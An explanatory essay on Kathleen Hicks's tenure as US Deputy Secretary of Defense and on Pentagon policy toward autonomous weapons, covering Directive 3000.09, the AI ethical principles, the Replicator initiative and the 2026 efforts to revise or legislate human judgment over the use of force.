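# Kathleen Hicks on human judgment and lethal autonomous weapons

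## Who Kathleen Hicks is and what the dispute is about

Kathleen Hicks was US Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-ranking civilian at the Pentagon, from February 2021 to January 2025. She pushed the armed forces to field thousands of autonomous systems, and she said that a human would always be responsible for the use of force. Campaigners against autonomous weapons reply that an official's promise cannot replace a legal ban.

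Campaigners opposed autonomous weapons well before Hicks took office. Heller (2023), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, dates the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to 2013 and counts more than 200 civil society organisations behind it, including Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. When Hicks approved a revised Pentagon policy on these weapons in January 2023, Human Rights Watch (2023) published a review within three weeks and found shortcomings similar to those of the old policy. Both sides want people to be accountable for what weapons do, but they disagree about what a person must do, and when, for that accountability to be meaningful.

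### From policy planner to deputy secretary

Hicks spent most of her career writing defence policy. According to *Kathleen H. Hicks*, her official biography from the Department of War (a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025), she started as an intern in the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1993 and stayed until 2006. She returned in 2009 to a post in charge of strategy, plans and forces, where she led work on the 2010 and 2012 documents that set out the military's purpose and needs. In 2012 the Senate confirmed her as principal deputy under secretary for policy. She held that post when the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, but Paul Scharre, now at the think tank CNAS, led the group that drafted it.

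Hicks directed the international security programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, from 2013 until she returned to government, according to *Kathleen H. Hicks*, the Department of Defense historical office's entry on her.

By then she already thought the military had too few uncrewed systems. *Move Fast and Scale*, her later account with her former speechwriter, Sherman, traces this view to two episodes. She saw Robert Gates, as defence secretary, struggle to persuade Air Force leaders that Predator and Reaper drones belonged in their future. Some years later she watched the Navy scale back its plans for a carrier-launched surveillance and strike drone, which eventually became a refuelling tanker. Hicks and Sherman allow that this may have been the wisest course for that aircraft, but they still concluded that the services would resist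 such systems unless someone at the top kept pushing.

Macaulay (2021), in *Who's Who in Defense*, describes the deputy secretary as an official who carries out the secretary's priorities, oversees the department's daily operations and manages its budget. Hicks and Sherman add that the deputy can direct resources and remove policies and procedures that delay a programme. Hicks could not spend money Congress had not approved, and she needed the secretary's backing, but she could sign rules that bound the whole department. She approved the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the reissued Directive 3000.09. It allows the deputy secretary to waive the senior review of a new autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need, which gave that power to the official who most wanted these systems fielded quickly.

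Hicks left office on 20 January 2025, when the Biden administration ended. The Belfer Center's *Kathleen Hicks* lists her as a senior fellow there and at Johns Hopkins University, and as a board member and adviser in the private sector. Her successors had no obligation to keep her policies. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

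### Who picks the target

US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, although news reports often suggest that it does. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Defense Primer* (2026) notes this and explains that the Pentagon classifies weapons by the human's role in choosing and attacking targets, not by how intelligent the machine is.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or target groups, that a human operator has selected. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, the gunner finds a tank in the sight, locks the missile onto it and fires. The missile then steers itself to the target while the gunner takes cover. People often call this arrangement "human in the loop".

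Under the directive, a "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. A missile that can home in on tanks after launch is therefore semi-autonomous if the crew fires it at a formation they have chosen and takes care that nothing else will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. If they send it to hunt for any tank of that model, the same missile is autonomous, with no change to the hardware. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a set of line-by-line notes on the directive, Scharre (2023) calls the definition of "specific target group" the directive's most significant clarification.

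Human-supervised weapons, or "human on the loop" weapons, can select and attack targets by themselves while an operator watches and can stop them. The Aegis combat system on US Navy ships can work this way. During a salvo of incoming missiles, there may be no time for an officer to decide on each one, so the crew can let the system select and engage targets while they monitor it. Scharre points out that Aegis also has modes with less autonomy, so the label applies to the mode rather than the ship. Under the directive, a supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon because it needs no further human input once active. It differs from other autonomous weapons in that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", though this protection depends on how much time they have to intervene.

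A fully autonomous weapon, also called "human out of the loop", doesn't need anyone watching it. One reported example is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition, which is a drone that stays in the air looking for a target and then dives on it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and it can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut the radio link. The description of it as autonomous calls for some caution because it comes from Ukrainian intelligence, a party to the war. Autonomy is appealing because a drone that must wait for permission to attack is useless once the enemy can block its signal. Senior American officials have not said publicly whether the United States has or is developing fully autonomous weapons.

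### Approval, judgment and responsibility

People who call for "human control" over weapons may want any of three things. The first is approval, meaning that a person authorises each strike. The second is judgment, meaning that commanders and operators understand the weapon and the situation well enough to decide sensibly how, when and where to use it. The third is responsibility, meaning that somebody answers for the result.

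The Pentagon requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The government explained in a 2018 white paper that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that what is appropriate can vary by weapon, by type of warfare, and even by function within the same weapon. According to a separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, someone must study the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then act by itself. An officer can therefore exercise all of this judgment at launch.

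Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition over a valley for an hour, set to attack any air-defence radar it detects. The commander has studied the area and believes that only enemy radars operate there. After forty minutes, the munition finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody approved that strike, and perhaps nobody on the commander's side knew that this radar existed. The commander is still clearly responsible, having ordered the mission, and investigators would start there if the radar turned out to have served a civilian airfield. The weapon therefore meets the standard of responsibility but not the standard of approval. Whether it meets the standard of judgment depends on how well the commander understood the valley and the munition.

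Aegis is a real example with the same result. A captain who lets the system engage on its own is responsible for what it shoots down, even though no one authorised the individual shots.

The best argument for the Pentagon's choice is a weakness in the approval standard. An operator who clicks "yes" on one computer-generated target after another, with a few seconds for each, fully meets that standard but may be exercising hardly any judgment. A commander who has spent a day studying the valley might well do better.

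Responsibility is much the easiest of the three to satisfy, because someone built every weapon and someone sent it. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on the Pentagon's own website, argues that humans are always in control of lethal autonomous weapons, since they design them, give them their missions and determine when and where to use them. If that is enough for control, every weapon passes the test, and the test is no help in deciding which weapons to allow. Deveraux also finds a gap in the existing policy and wants the department to codify guidance on how troops should use such weapons. Another difficulty is that a commander who took every reasonable precaution may have broken no law, even if the munition killed the wrong people, so that someone is responsible on paper but no one is liable to punishment. The Congressional Research Service lists accountability among the concerns behind the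 calls for a ban.

Officials also treat these standards as the same. In 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that policy ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official cited Directive 3000.09 as maintaining that a human operator has always been in the loop, and placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command. The official was right about responsibility but wrong about the loop. The directive never uses that phrase and does not require a person to approve each strike.

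The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several American allies' wordings. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's wording combines judgment and care with clear human responsibility. In September 2025 forty-two states called for "meaningful human control", the standard that advocates of a ban favour. Under it, a person must understand and limit a particular use of force and be able to intervene. This requires more than a sound decision at launch, but not necessarily approval of every shot.

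### The 2020 principles and the memorandum of May 2021

Hicks did not write the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Mark Esper, defence secretary in the first Trump administration, adopted them in February 2020, on the recommendation of the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body that had consulted for 15 months. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives all five, and they cover combat and office work alike:

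- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and how it came about, with methods and data sources that others can audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
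- Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

The "responsible" principle puts judgment and responsibility in a single sentence, which may be one reason people confuse them. The "governable" principle comes closest to a concrete safeguard on a weapon, since it calls for an off switch. None of the principles requires approval of individual strikes.

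On 26 May 2021, less than four months into the job, Hicks signed a three-page memorandum, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021). She reaffirmed the five principles and applied them to all of the department's AI, "of any scale", including autonomous systems for warfighting. She also set six lines of work: governance, troops' trust in their systems, the life cycle of AI products, military requirements, cooperation with outsiders and allies, and the workforce.

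Most of the memorandum sets out tasks and deadlines. Hicks put the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's central AI office, in charge of coordination. The services, the Joint Staff and many other offices had 14 days to name representatives, at the level of colonel or the civilian equivalent, to a working council. The council had 120 days to report on how to write responsible AI into procurement. Its main task was a department-wide strategy, with a first version due in 90 days and a final one in 150, in late October 2021. The Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), which the council prepared under this order, is dated June 2022, about eight months after that deadline.

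Hicks made real administrative changes. The 2020 announcement had already made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the focal point for the principles, and she added a council with named members and a timetable that others could check. In October 2024 she was still presenting such work as leadership. She told a forum on responsible AI that the Pentagon had tried "to be a global leader in establishing responsible policies" (Olay, 2024, *Deputy Defense Secretary highlights DOD's commitment to responsible AI use*).

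But the memorandum did not regulate any particular weapon, and the word "weapon" does not occur in it. Under the memorandum, a loitering munition's AI had to be traceable and governable, but there were no rules on which targets the munition could attack or whether a person had to approve the attack. The rules for weapons were in Directive 3000.09, which in the summer of 2021 was still in its 2012 version and predated the principles by more than seven years. Scharre notes that it was unclear how the directive and the principles related until Hicks approved a new version of the directive in January 2023 that included the five principles.

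## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 contains the weapons rules that Hicks's 2021 memorandum left out. The Pentagon reissued it on 25 January 2023, and its first page lists Hicks as the approving official. Ash Carter issued the original in 2012 while holding the same post, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

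In a short statement in the Department of Defense's release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, Hicks said that the Pentagon was committed to developing and using all its weapons "in a responsible and lawful manner", and that the update would help it lead in safety as well as in new systems. She did not mention human judgment, a phrase that appears further down the release in the department's list of requirements.

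The directive sets conditions on the design, testing and approval of autonomous weapons. It does not ban them or require a person to approve each strike. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the rewrite, told reporters on the day of its release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

### Judgment and testing

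The central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the rule governs design, a weapon can comply even if the officer using it is careless. Other clauses require anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Each service must also certify that its operators have the training to exercise the required judgment. The glossary does not define "human judgment" or "appropriate", though it does define technical terms such as "state transition matrix".

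Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. Testers also look for behaviour that nobody designed or expected, and changes made after the first operational tests require more testing. These requirements still apply if a service buys the weapon through a faster procurement route.

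The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to eliminate them. It adds that minimising failure does not mean never engaging targets.

### Who reviews a weapon, and who can skip the review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking US military officer, take part in both reviews, but the third official and the evidence considered differ between them.

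| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third reviewer | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the interface, training and doctrine allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
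| Risk | The design and plan of use account for risks to people and things that are not targets | Monitoring is in place to catch changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

An approved weapon goes back to the start if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

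- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

Aegis, when it shoots down missiles aimed at its own ship, appears to fit the second exemption.

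Whether a weapon is exempt depends on how the military intends to use it. The Pentagon must keep a written record of each exemption decision, but the directive is unclear about who decides. A working group of officials, new in 2023, can advise a service that asks. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon in ways its exemption does not cover without going through the review.

In "cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary to waive them. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the testing rules, the separate duty to conduct a legal review and the human judgment requirement still apply. It is narrower than critics sometimes imply, but the clause does not define urgency or put an end date on the waiver. It also removes the only point at which senior officials from outside the service have to agree that the testing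 was good enough.

### A drone that hunts radars

Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that can search a fixed area for two hours and strike any air-defence radar its software recognises. Like the munition over the valley, the drone searches for a type of target, so it counts as autonomous, and no exemption applies. The Air Force would need both approvals even if an operator watched the drone throughout and could call off an attack, because supervised weapons that use lethal force are exempt only when they are used to defend something.

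People exercise most of their judgment before the drone finds anything. Engineers decide which signals count as an air-defence radar and how certain the software must be. The reviewers decide whether those choices are good enough. A commander then chooses the area and the two hours, relying on intelligence about what is there, and an operator launches the drone. After that, a person can affect the outcome only if the drone has a working link. The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions off, but it does not require an unbroken link.

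At the first review, the officials would ask what keeps the drone inside its area. If its navigation fails, it has to stop or get instructions from an operator, and if the enemy has jammed the link, it can only stop. They would also ask how it distinguishes an air-defence radar from one at a civilian airport, and whether a cheap decoy could lure it elsewhere.

A harder case is a genuine enemy radar parked beside a block of flats. The software could identify the radar correctly but fail to detect the flats. The reviewers must check that the design and the plan for using it account for such risks, which in practice might mean keeping the drone away from towns. At the second review they would expect test results on all this, and evidence that crews understand what the drone cannot detect. If engineers later trained the software to recognise missile launchers as well, that change would probably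 require a new review.

Suppose the drone destroys a civilian weather radar and kills two technicians. If the commander knew about the station, or could easily have found out, the commander failed to take appropriate care and may have broken the law of war. If the operator typed in the wrong coordinates, investigators would examine that error first. If everyone did their job but the software misread a signal in a way that no test had revealed, the directive treats the fault as something to fix through more testing and reprogramming. Personnel remain responsible under the AI principles, but the directive does not specify which of them answers for a fault like this, and it contains no penalties of its own. If the drone's review had been waived, some of the responsibility would also rest with the deputy secretary, the only official who can grant that waiver under the directive.

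### What changed from 2012

The update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons changed little, according to the people who rewrote it. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change". The Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and he said "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, Breaking Defense reported. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also judged that the new version clarified the policy more than it changed it.

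One interviewee told Breaking Defense that under the old text it "wasn't necessarily clear what to do" to start a review. The new text added the working group, a flow chart and the five AI principles. It also specified when a modified weapon needs a new review, and it required weapons to stay within a geographic area as well as a time limit.

Human Rights Watch, writing with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, welcomed some of this but found that other edits weakened the policy. Its strongest example is the Pentagon's deletion of the word "control" in several places. An unnamed official told campaigners at a briefing that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to drop it. The deletion is substantive because advocates of a ban want control guaranteed.

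Two of Human Rights Watch's other objections look weaker given the full text. The group noted that the 2012 procedures were meant to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while the new policy uses the phrase "sufficient confidence". But the stated purpose of the 2023 chapter on testing is still to "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated and are robust enough to minimise failures. The group also worried that the new definition of an "unintended engagement" covers only force aimed at the wrong target, and so leaves out harm to civilian infrastructure near the right one. However, the definition also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so damage to the flats beside the radar would count if it exceeded what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allowed.

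### How elastic is "appropriate"?

The more serious criticism, from Human Rights Watch and the clinic, is that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. Two hours over a fixed area may be fine for the radar drone, but the directive offers no way to tell whether two days would be, or an area the size of a province. In practice, three senior officials decide whether the level of judgment is appropriate.

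The Pentagon said in a 2018 white paper that the right level of human judgment varies by weapon, so reviewers must decide it case by case. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an interview from before the rewrite in which Horowitz said that "the fundamental approach in the directive remains sound". CSIS described the senior review as incredibly rigorous.

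This is a reasonable answer if the reviews happen and people outside the Pentagon can learn the results. There is little evidence of either. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, more than six years after the first directive, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. That might only mean nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one. In January 2023 an official refused to tell campaigners whether this had changed. Nine months after the reissue, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials still would not discuss specific weapons. A flexible standard can gain a clear meaning through a record of decisions, as "reasonable" has in the courts, but not if the decisions stay secret.

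The department can also waive the review, and it can change or replace the directive without a vote in Congress. Human Rights Watch and the clinic urge the United States to limit its use of the waiver and to adopt a national law or policy that also covers agencies the directive does not bind, such as the CIA.

Horowitz, by then out of government, told NOTUS in June 2026 that he was not very worried about a rewrite, because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. He also thought Congress could make a difference by putting the human role in decisions about force into law, which comes close to conceding that the department's own rule is not enough. His trust in the military is more convincing for some risks than for others. Any air force has strong reasons to reject a drone that might attack its own radars, but weaker reasons to reject one that might attack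 a foreign weather station. An outside rule would do the most good in cases like the second.

### The order to rewrite it

The 2023 directive could have stayed in force for up to ten years. On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for meeting legal obligations. It does not specify what should happen to the human judgment requirement, the senior review or the waiver.

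Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In the passages DefenseScoop published, he warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that the host country would withdraw American basing or overflight rights. He asked for answers by 26 June.

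The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026. The 2023 text is therefore the latest known version, but it may no longer be in force.

### What S.4697 would put into law

Three days after Trump's order, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S.4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would write much of the directive into law, including both rounds of review by the same officials, and it has no waiver for urgent military need. It would also hold the Pentagon to the AI principles, and to the strategy prepared under Hicks's 2021 memorandum, as they stood on 1 January 2025, less than three weeks before Hicks left office.

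The bill is firmer than the directive on responsibility. For each engagement "or class of engagements", the Pentagon would have to identify a commander who is accountable however much the AI contributed, and who exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. This wording would bring back the term "control". The weapon would have to keep records of its targeting data and logic, which would help explain why the radar drone struck a weather station. But the bill defines the accountable commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, who could be a general far from the launch. And because one commander can answer for a whole class of engagements, the bill still does not require approval of each strike.

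Under its toughest clause, an uncrewed weapon that loses its communications link could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. This could be decisive for the radar drone, since the enemy would certainly try to jam it. But the clause lets operators select "specific types of targets" in advance, so Pentagon lawyers could argue that an order to attack a certain model of radar counts as selection.

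The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 8 June. Two days later the committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft's provisions on autonomous weapons came largely from a different proposal, by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted the provisions, which would write the existing review process into law, require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, and set up a database of failures and near misses. They keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association treats the new design requirements as an elaboration of that phrase, but NOTUS found that the text still did not explain what the judgment would look like. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have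 to check that the weapons work, although the department's budget request that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee's provisions were not yet law in early December. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was still weighing chip export controls for the same defence bill.

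## Replicator and the promise of responsible autonomy

On 28 August 2023, seven months after approving the new directive, Hicks announced the Replicator initiative at a defence industry conference. She promised to field autonomous systems faster and in larger numbers than the Pentagon ever had. The goal was "multiple thousands" of systems within 18 to 24 months, or by the end of August 2025.

### What Hicks announced

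Replicator's purpose was to offset China's numbers. *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) quotes Hicks as saying that China's biggest advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." The United States had long preferred platforms that were "large, exquisite, expensive, and few". Hicks wanted to keep those and add others that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". The military calls such systems attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. In November she told reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2023) that she had in mind units costing tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than millions. She also ruled out the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft for Replicator, an uncrewed jet that Klare had thought the program might speed up.

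Hicks gave more detail in a second speech on 6 September. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she described solar-powered sensor pods at sea, ground vehicles that scout ahead of troops, and flocks of aircraft flying at many altitudes. Klare reported that some systems would only gather intelligence and others would carry weapons. An autonomous system is therefore not always an autonomous weapon. For example, a drone boat can steer itself across an ocean while people ashore make every decision about force. Hicks set a goal for the total number of systems, but she did not say in these speeches how many would select their own targets.

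Hicks asked for no new money in the 2024 budget and created no new programme. Instead, senior officials would pick promising projects that the services already had under way and remove obstacles to them.

The idea had taken shape that June in Hicks's office, where her innovation adviser, Joy Shanaberger, first presented it as a "Trojan Horse". Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the rewrite of the weapons directive, was involved from early on. Hicks and Sherman recall that he was especially influential in judging whether thousands of systems in two years was feasible. But the charter that went around the department for agreement left out the name and the choice of autonomous systems as the first project. Hicks had seen other leaders' ideas watered down, and she kept the group involved small until the speech.

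### What "full stop" promised

Hicks addressed the ethical objection on 6 September. "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," she said, according to The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense*. She described the Pentagon's policy as "clear and well-established".

Hicks promised human responsibility, which is an easy promise to keep, but not human approval or judgment. Some of her audience may have thought she promised more. The Hill's summary of the policy put human judgment "before any use of force", which sounds like approval of each strike.

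Aditi Kumar's description of the policy was much closer to the directive than Hicks's. Kumar was deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms and that coordinated Replicator. In February 2024 she told an audience in Silicon Valley that the policy does not require a human in the loop, but does require "human judgment in the deployment of these weapons systems" (The Washington Times, 2024). If Hicks had used this wording on 6 September, her assurance would have sounded considerably weaker.

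The difference grows with the number of weapons. In a war over Taiwan, an American commander might release 200 loitering munitions, set to attack landing craft, over a stretch of sea. Jamming might cut the radio links within minutes, and over the next hour the munitions might hit thirty vessels, including a ferry full of civilians. The commander would be responsible for all thirty attacks but would have made only one decision, before any of those vessels came into view.

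Whether anyone judged the attack on the ferry depends on whether the commander knew that ferries used those waters, how reliably the software had distinguished ferries from landing craft in tests, and how quickly the intelligence would go out of date. Knowing who the commander was does not answer these questions. In an area with no civilian traffic, a single decision might be enough for all 200 munitions. But there would be a responsible commander in both cases, so Hicks's assurance is no help in telling a careful launch from a reckless one.

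Replicator was moving towards systems that act together. Hicks and Sherman write that the second group of systems, which Hicks approved in summer 2024, emphasised software for "collaborative autonomy" among different kinds of craft. If such software also divides targets among armed drones, a commander will find it harder to predict which drone will attack which target.

### The case for building them

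Hicks defended autonomous systems with several arguments over the following year, and they vary a good deal in strength.

Hicks said on 6 September that "integrating autonomy into weapons systems is nothing new" and that the military knew how to do it responsibly. Autonomy in weapons is indeed not new, and Aegis is an example. But Aegis defends its own ship while the crew watches, whereas a loitering munition searches for something to attack, so experience with Aegis is limited evidence that the military can use loitering munitions responsibly. That November, *Pentagon’s AI initiatives accelerate hard decisions on lethal autonomous weapons* (Bajak, 2023) listed uses of military AI that included piloting small surveillance drones, tracking soldiers' fitness and predicting aircraft maintenance, which are very different from choosing targets.

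Precedent also fails to answer the moral objection. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told The New York Times, in remarks Klare quotes, that the Pentagon was "stepping over a moral line by outsourcing killing to machines". She objected to computer sensors taking human life. Someone can object to that and still accept a ship's computer shooting down a missile.

Hicks's second argument was that these systems would "put fewer people in the line of fire". Admiral Samuel Paparo made the same case more bluntly at the Silicon Valley meeting in February 2024, saying that the military should never send a person to do something dangerous that a machine could do. Protecting American troops is a strong argument, but mostly for uncrewed systems in general, since a remotely piloted drone also keeps its pilot out of danger. Autonomy adds protection mainly where jamming would cut the pilot's link and the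 military would otherwise send a crew, as could well happen in a war with China. The argument does not address the danger to civilians near the target. Klare reported that arms control and human rights groups feared unintended attacks on civilians if the Pentagon deployed such weapons quickly.

In January 2024 Hicks went further and denied that safety reduced effectiveness. "These aren't trade-offs, they're one and the same," she told an interviewer at a summit held by the venture capital firm a16z. She was talking about responsible AI and autonomy in general, and had just mentioned a Pentagon project on large language models. She had made a similar point on 2 November 2023, at a press briefing where she released the department's AI strategy. "Safety is critical because unsafe systems are ineffective systems," she said, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy*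 (2023).

This is right about a munition that turns on its own side or crashes on launch, but much less convincing for cheap weapons used in large numbers. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address* (2024) explains that the low price of attritable systems lets commanders tolerate more risk in using them. A swarm is effective if a fifth of it goes astray and the rest sink the landing craft, but its safety depends on where the stray weapons come down. The directive reflects a trade-off, since it does not require developers to eliminate unintended attacks.

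Hicks was more careful when she spoke about speed. "We have to be responsible and rapid," she said in a keynote on 21 February 2024, Inside Defense reported. On 29 October, she told a forum on responsible AI that the military could not choose between the two, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use* (2024). "It has to be both," she said. She thus at least conceded that people in a hurry may be tempted to skimp on safety.

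Hicks had some evidence that speed and responsibility could go together. Much of the time Replicator saved came from reducing paperwork. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and a military service would each spend weeks confirming that a system met an approved need. Under Replicator, they settled it together on a secure call. Hicks said in August 2024 that this was different from "building fighter jets before the design is done", and a shorter memo chain does not itself make a weapon less safe. She was also willing to hold technology back. The Washington Times reports that in 2023 she judged most commercially available AI systems too immature to meet the government's ethical rules.

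Testing is harder to speed up. Klare quotes Brett Darcey, a vice president at the drone maker Shield AI, as saying that engineers must test the software "enough to make sure that we trust it", and that this was still years away for the Air Force's uncrewed jet. Replicator did not include that jet, but its simpler systems raised a similar problem. At the Defense Writers Group, a reporter described a company that could make 500 boats fall into formation "tomorrow" but was a long way from the complex behaviour everyone wanted. Hicks replied that software improves much faster than a traditional weapons platform. Faster improvement helps with the deadline, but frequent updates also mean more of the retesting that the directive requires. Hicks and Sherman do not mention whether she ever used her power to waive the senior review.

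Her weakest argument appeals to democratic values. In March 2024 she said the American approach to AI "reflects our ethics and democratic values", and that the Pentagon was mindful of the technology's dangers. "That's why we always have a human responsible for the use of force," she added, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon official says US values will outcompete Beijing in AI*. She contrasted this with using AI to censor and repress people, which she said the United States does not do.

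That may be a fair contrast in domestic politics, but it establishes little about weapons. Any army with a chain of command, including China's, can name a responsible officer. Democracies do have an advantage, because legislators, courts and reporters can find out what the military has done and object to it. To do that here, they would have to know something about the weapons. Responding to an article by Hicks in June 2023, Josh Wallin of CNAS observed that the department was "openly and loudly positioning itself as a responsible player", but also thought that it could go further on potentially lethal AI (Wallin, 2023).

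### What outsiders could check

When Hicks met the Defense Writers Group in November 2023, she was about three weeks from choosing the first systems. "I would not necessarily say the candidates will be announced," she told them. She reasoned that Replicator should create dilemmas for China and that a published list would help Chinese planners prepare.

Within days of Hicks's first speech, China's state broadcaster ran a programme on Replicator that featured a hologram of her. Hicks and Sherman add that the Chinese and Russians were intent on stealing information about new American weapons. The Pentagon reviewed the cyber defences of participating firms before confirming their involvement. It announced its first selections in May 2024, about five months after Hicks had made them. Later that month she confirmed the first deliveries but did not identify the systems or say where they had gone,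 according to Defense Daily's *First Replicator Unmanned Systems Delivered ‘Earlier This Month,’ Hicks Says* (2024).

The 2024 defence spending law put Replicator's funding at "more than $200,000,000". Hicks and Sherman disclose that the true total was higher, and that the Pentagon and Congress had agreed to give only an approximate figure.

Hicks responded to complaints about secrecy by citing congressional oversight. "There's nothing hidden from Congress," she said in January 2024, pointing out that legislators had to approve all the funding. By August her department had given nearly 40 briefings on Capitol Hill in less than a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon No. 2 Hicks defends her Replicator drone initiative after Hill scrutiny* (2024). She complained that Congress could not sustain this depth of engagement for every programme.

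This was real oversight, and it is the best reply to the charge that nobody outside the Pentagon could check on Replicator, but it is unclear how much of it concerned human judgment. Hicks and Sherman recall that in interviews and press conferences, Hicks was asked most often which systems were included, what they would cost, and where the money would come from. Full answers to those questions would not tell a legislator whether a drone picks its own targets.

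The public could check even less. People knew that one product was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from AeroVironment, but whether it counts as autonomous depends on how crews will use it, which they could not learn from its name. To test Hicks's promise, an outsider would need to know which modes the military had approved, how they had performed in tests and whether senior officials had reviewed them.

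Some of what the Pentagon withheld could help an enemy, but the department could have published how many weapons had passed or failed senior review, or received a waiver, without naming any of them. Hicks said in November 2023 that "the department does overclassify", though she was speaking generally, not about Replicator.

### What Replicator delivered

In March 2024, Hicks disclosed that Replicator would cost about $1 billion, split roughly evenly over two years. At $200,000 apiece, that would buy 5,000 systems if none of it went on software or integration, so the goal was at least plausible in theory. Congress then made the schedule harder to keep by passing the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passing a regular one for 2025.

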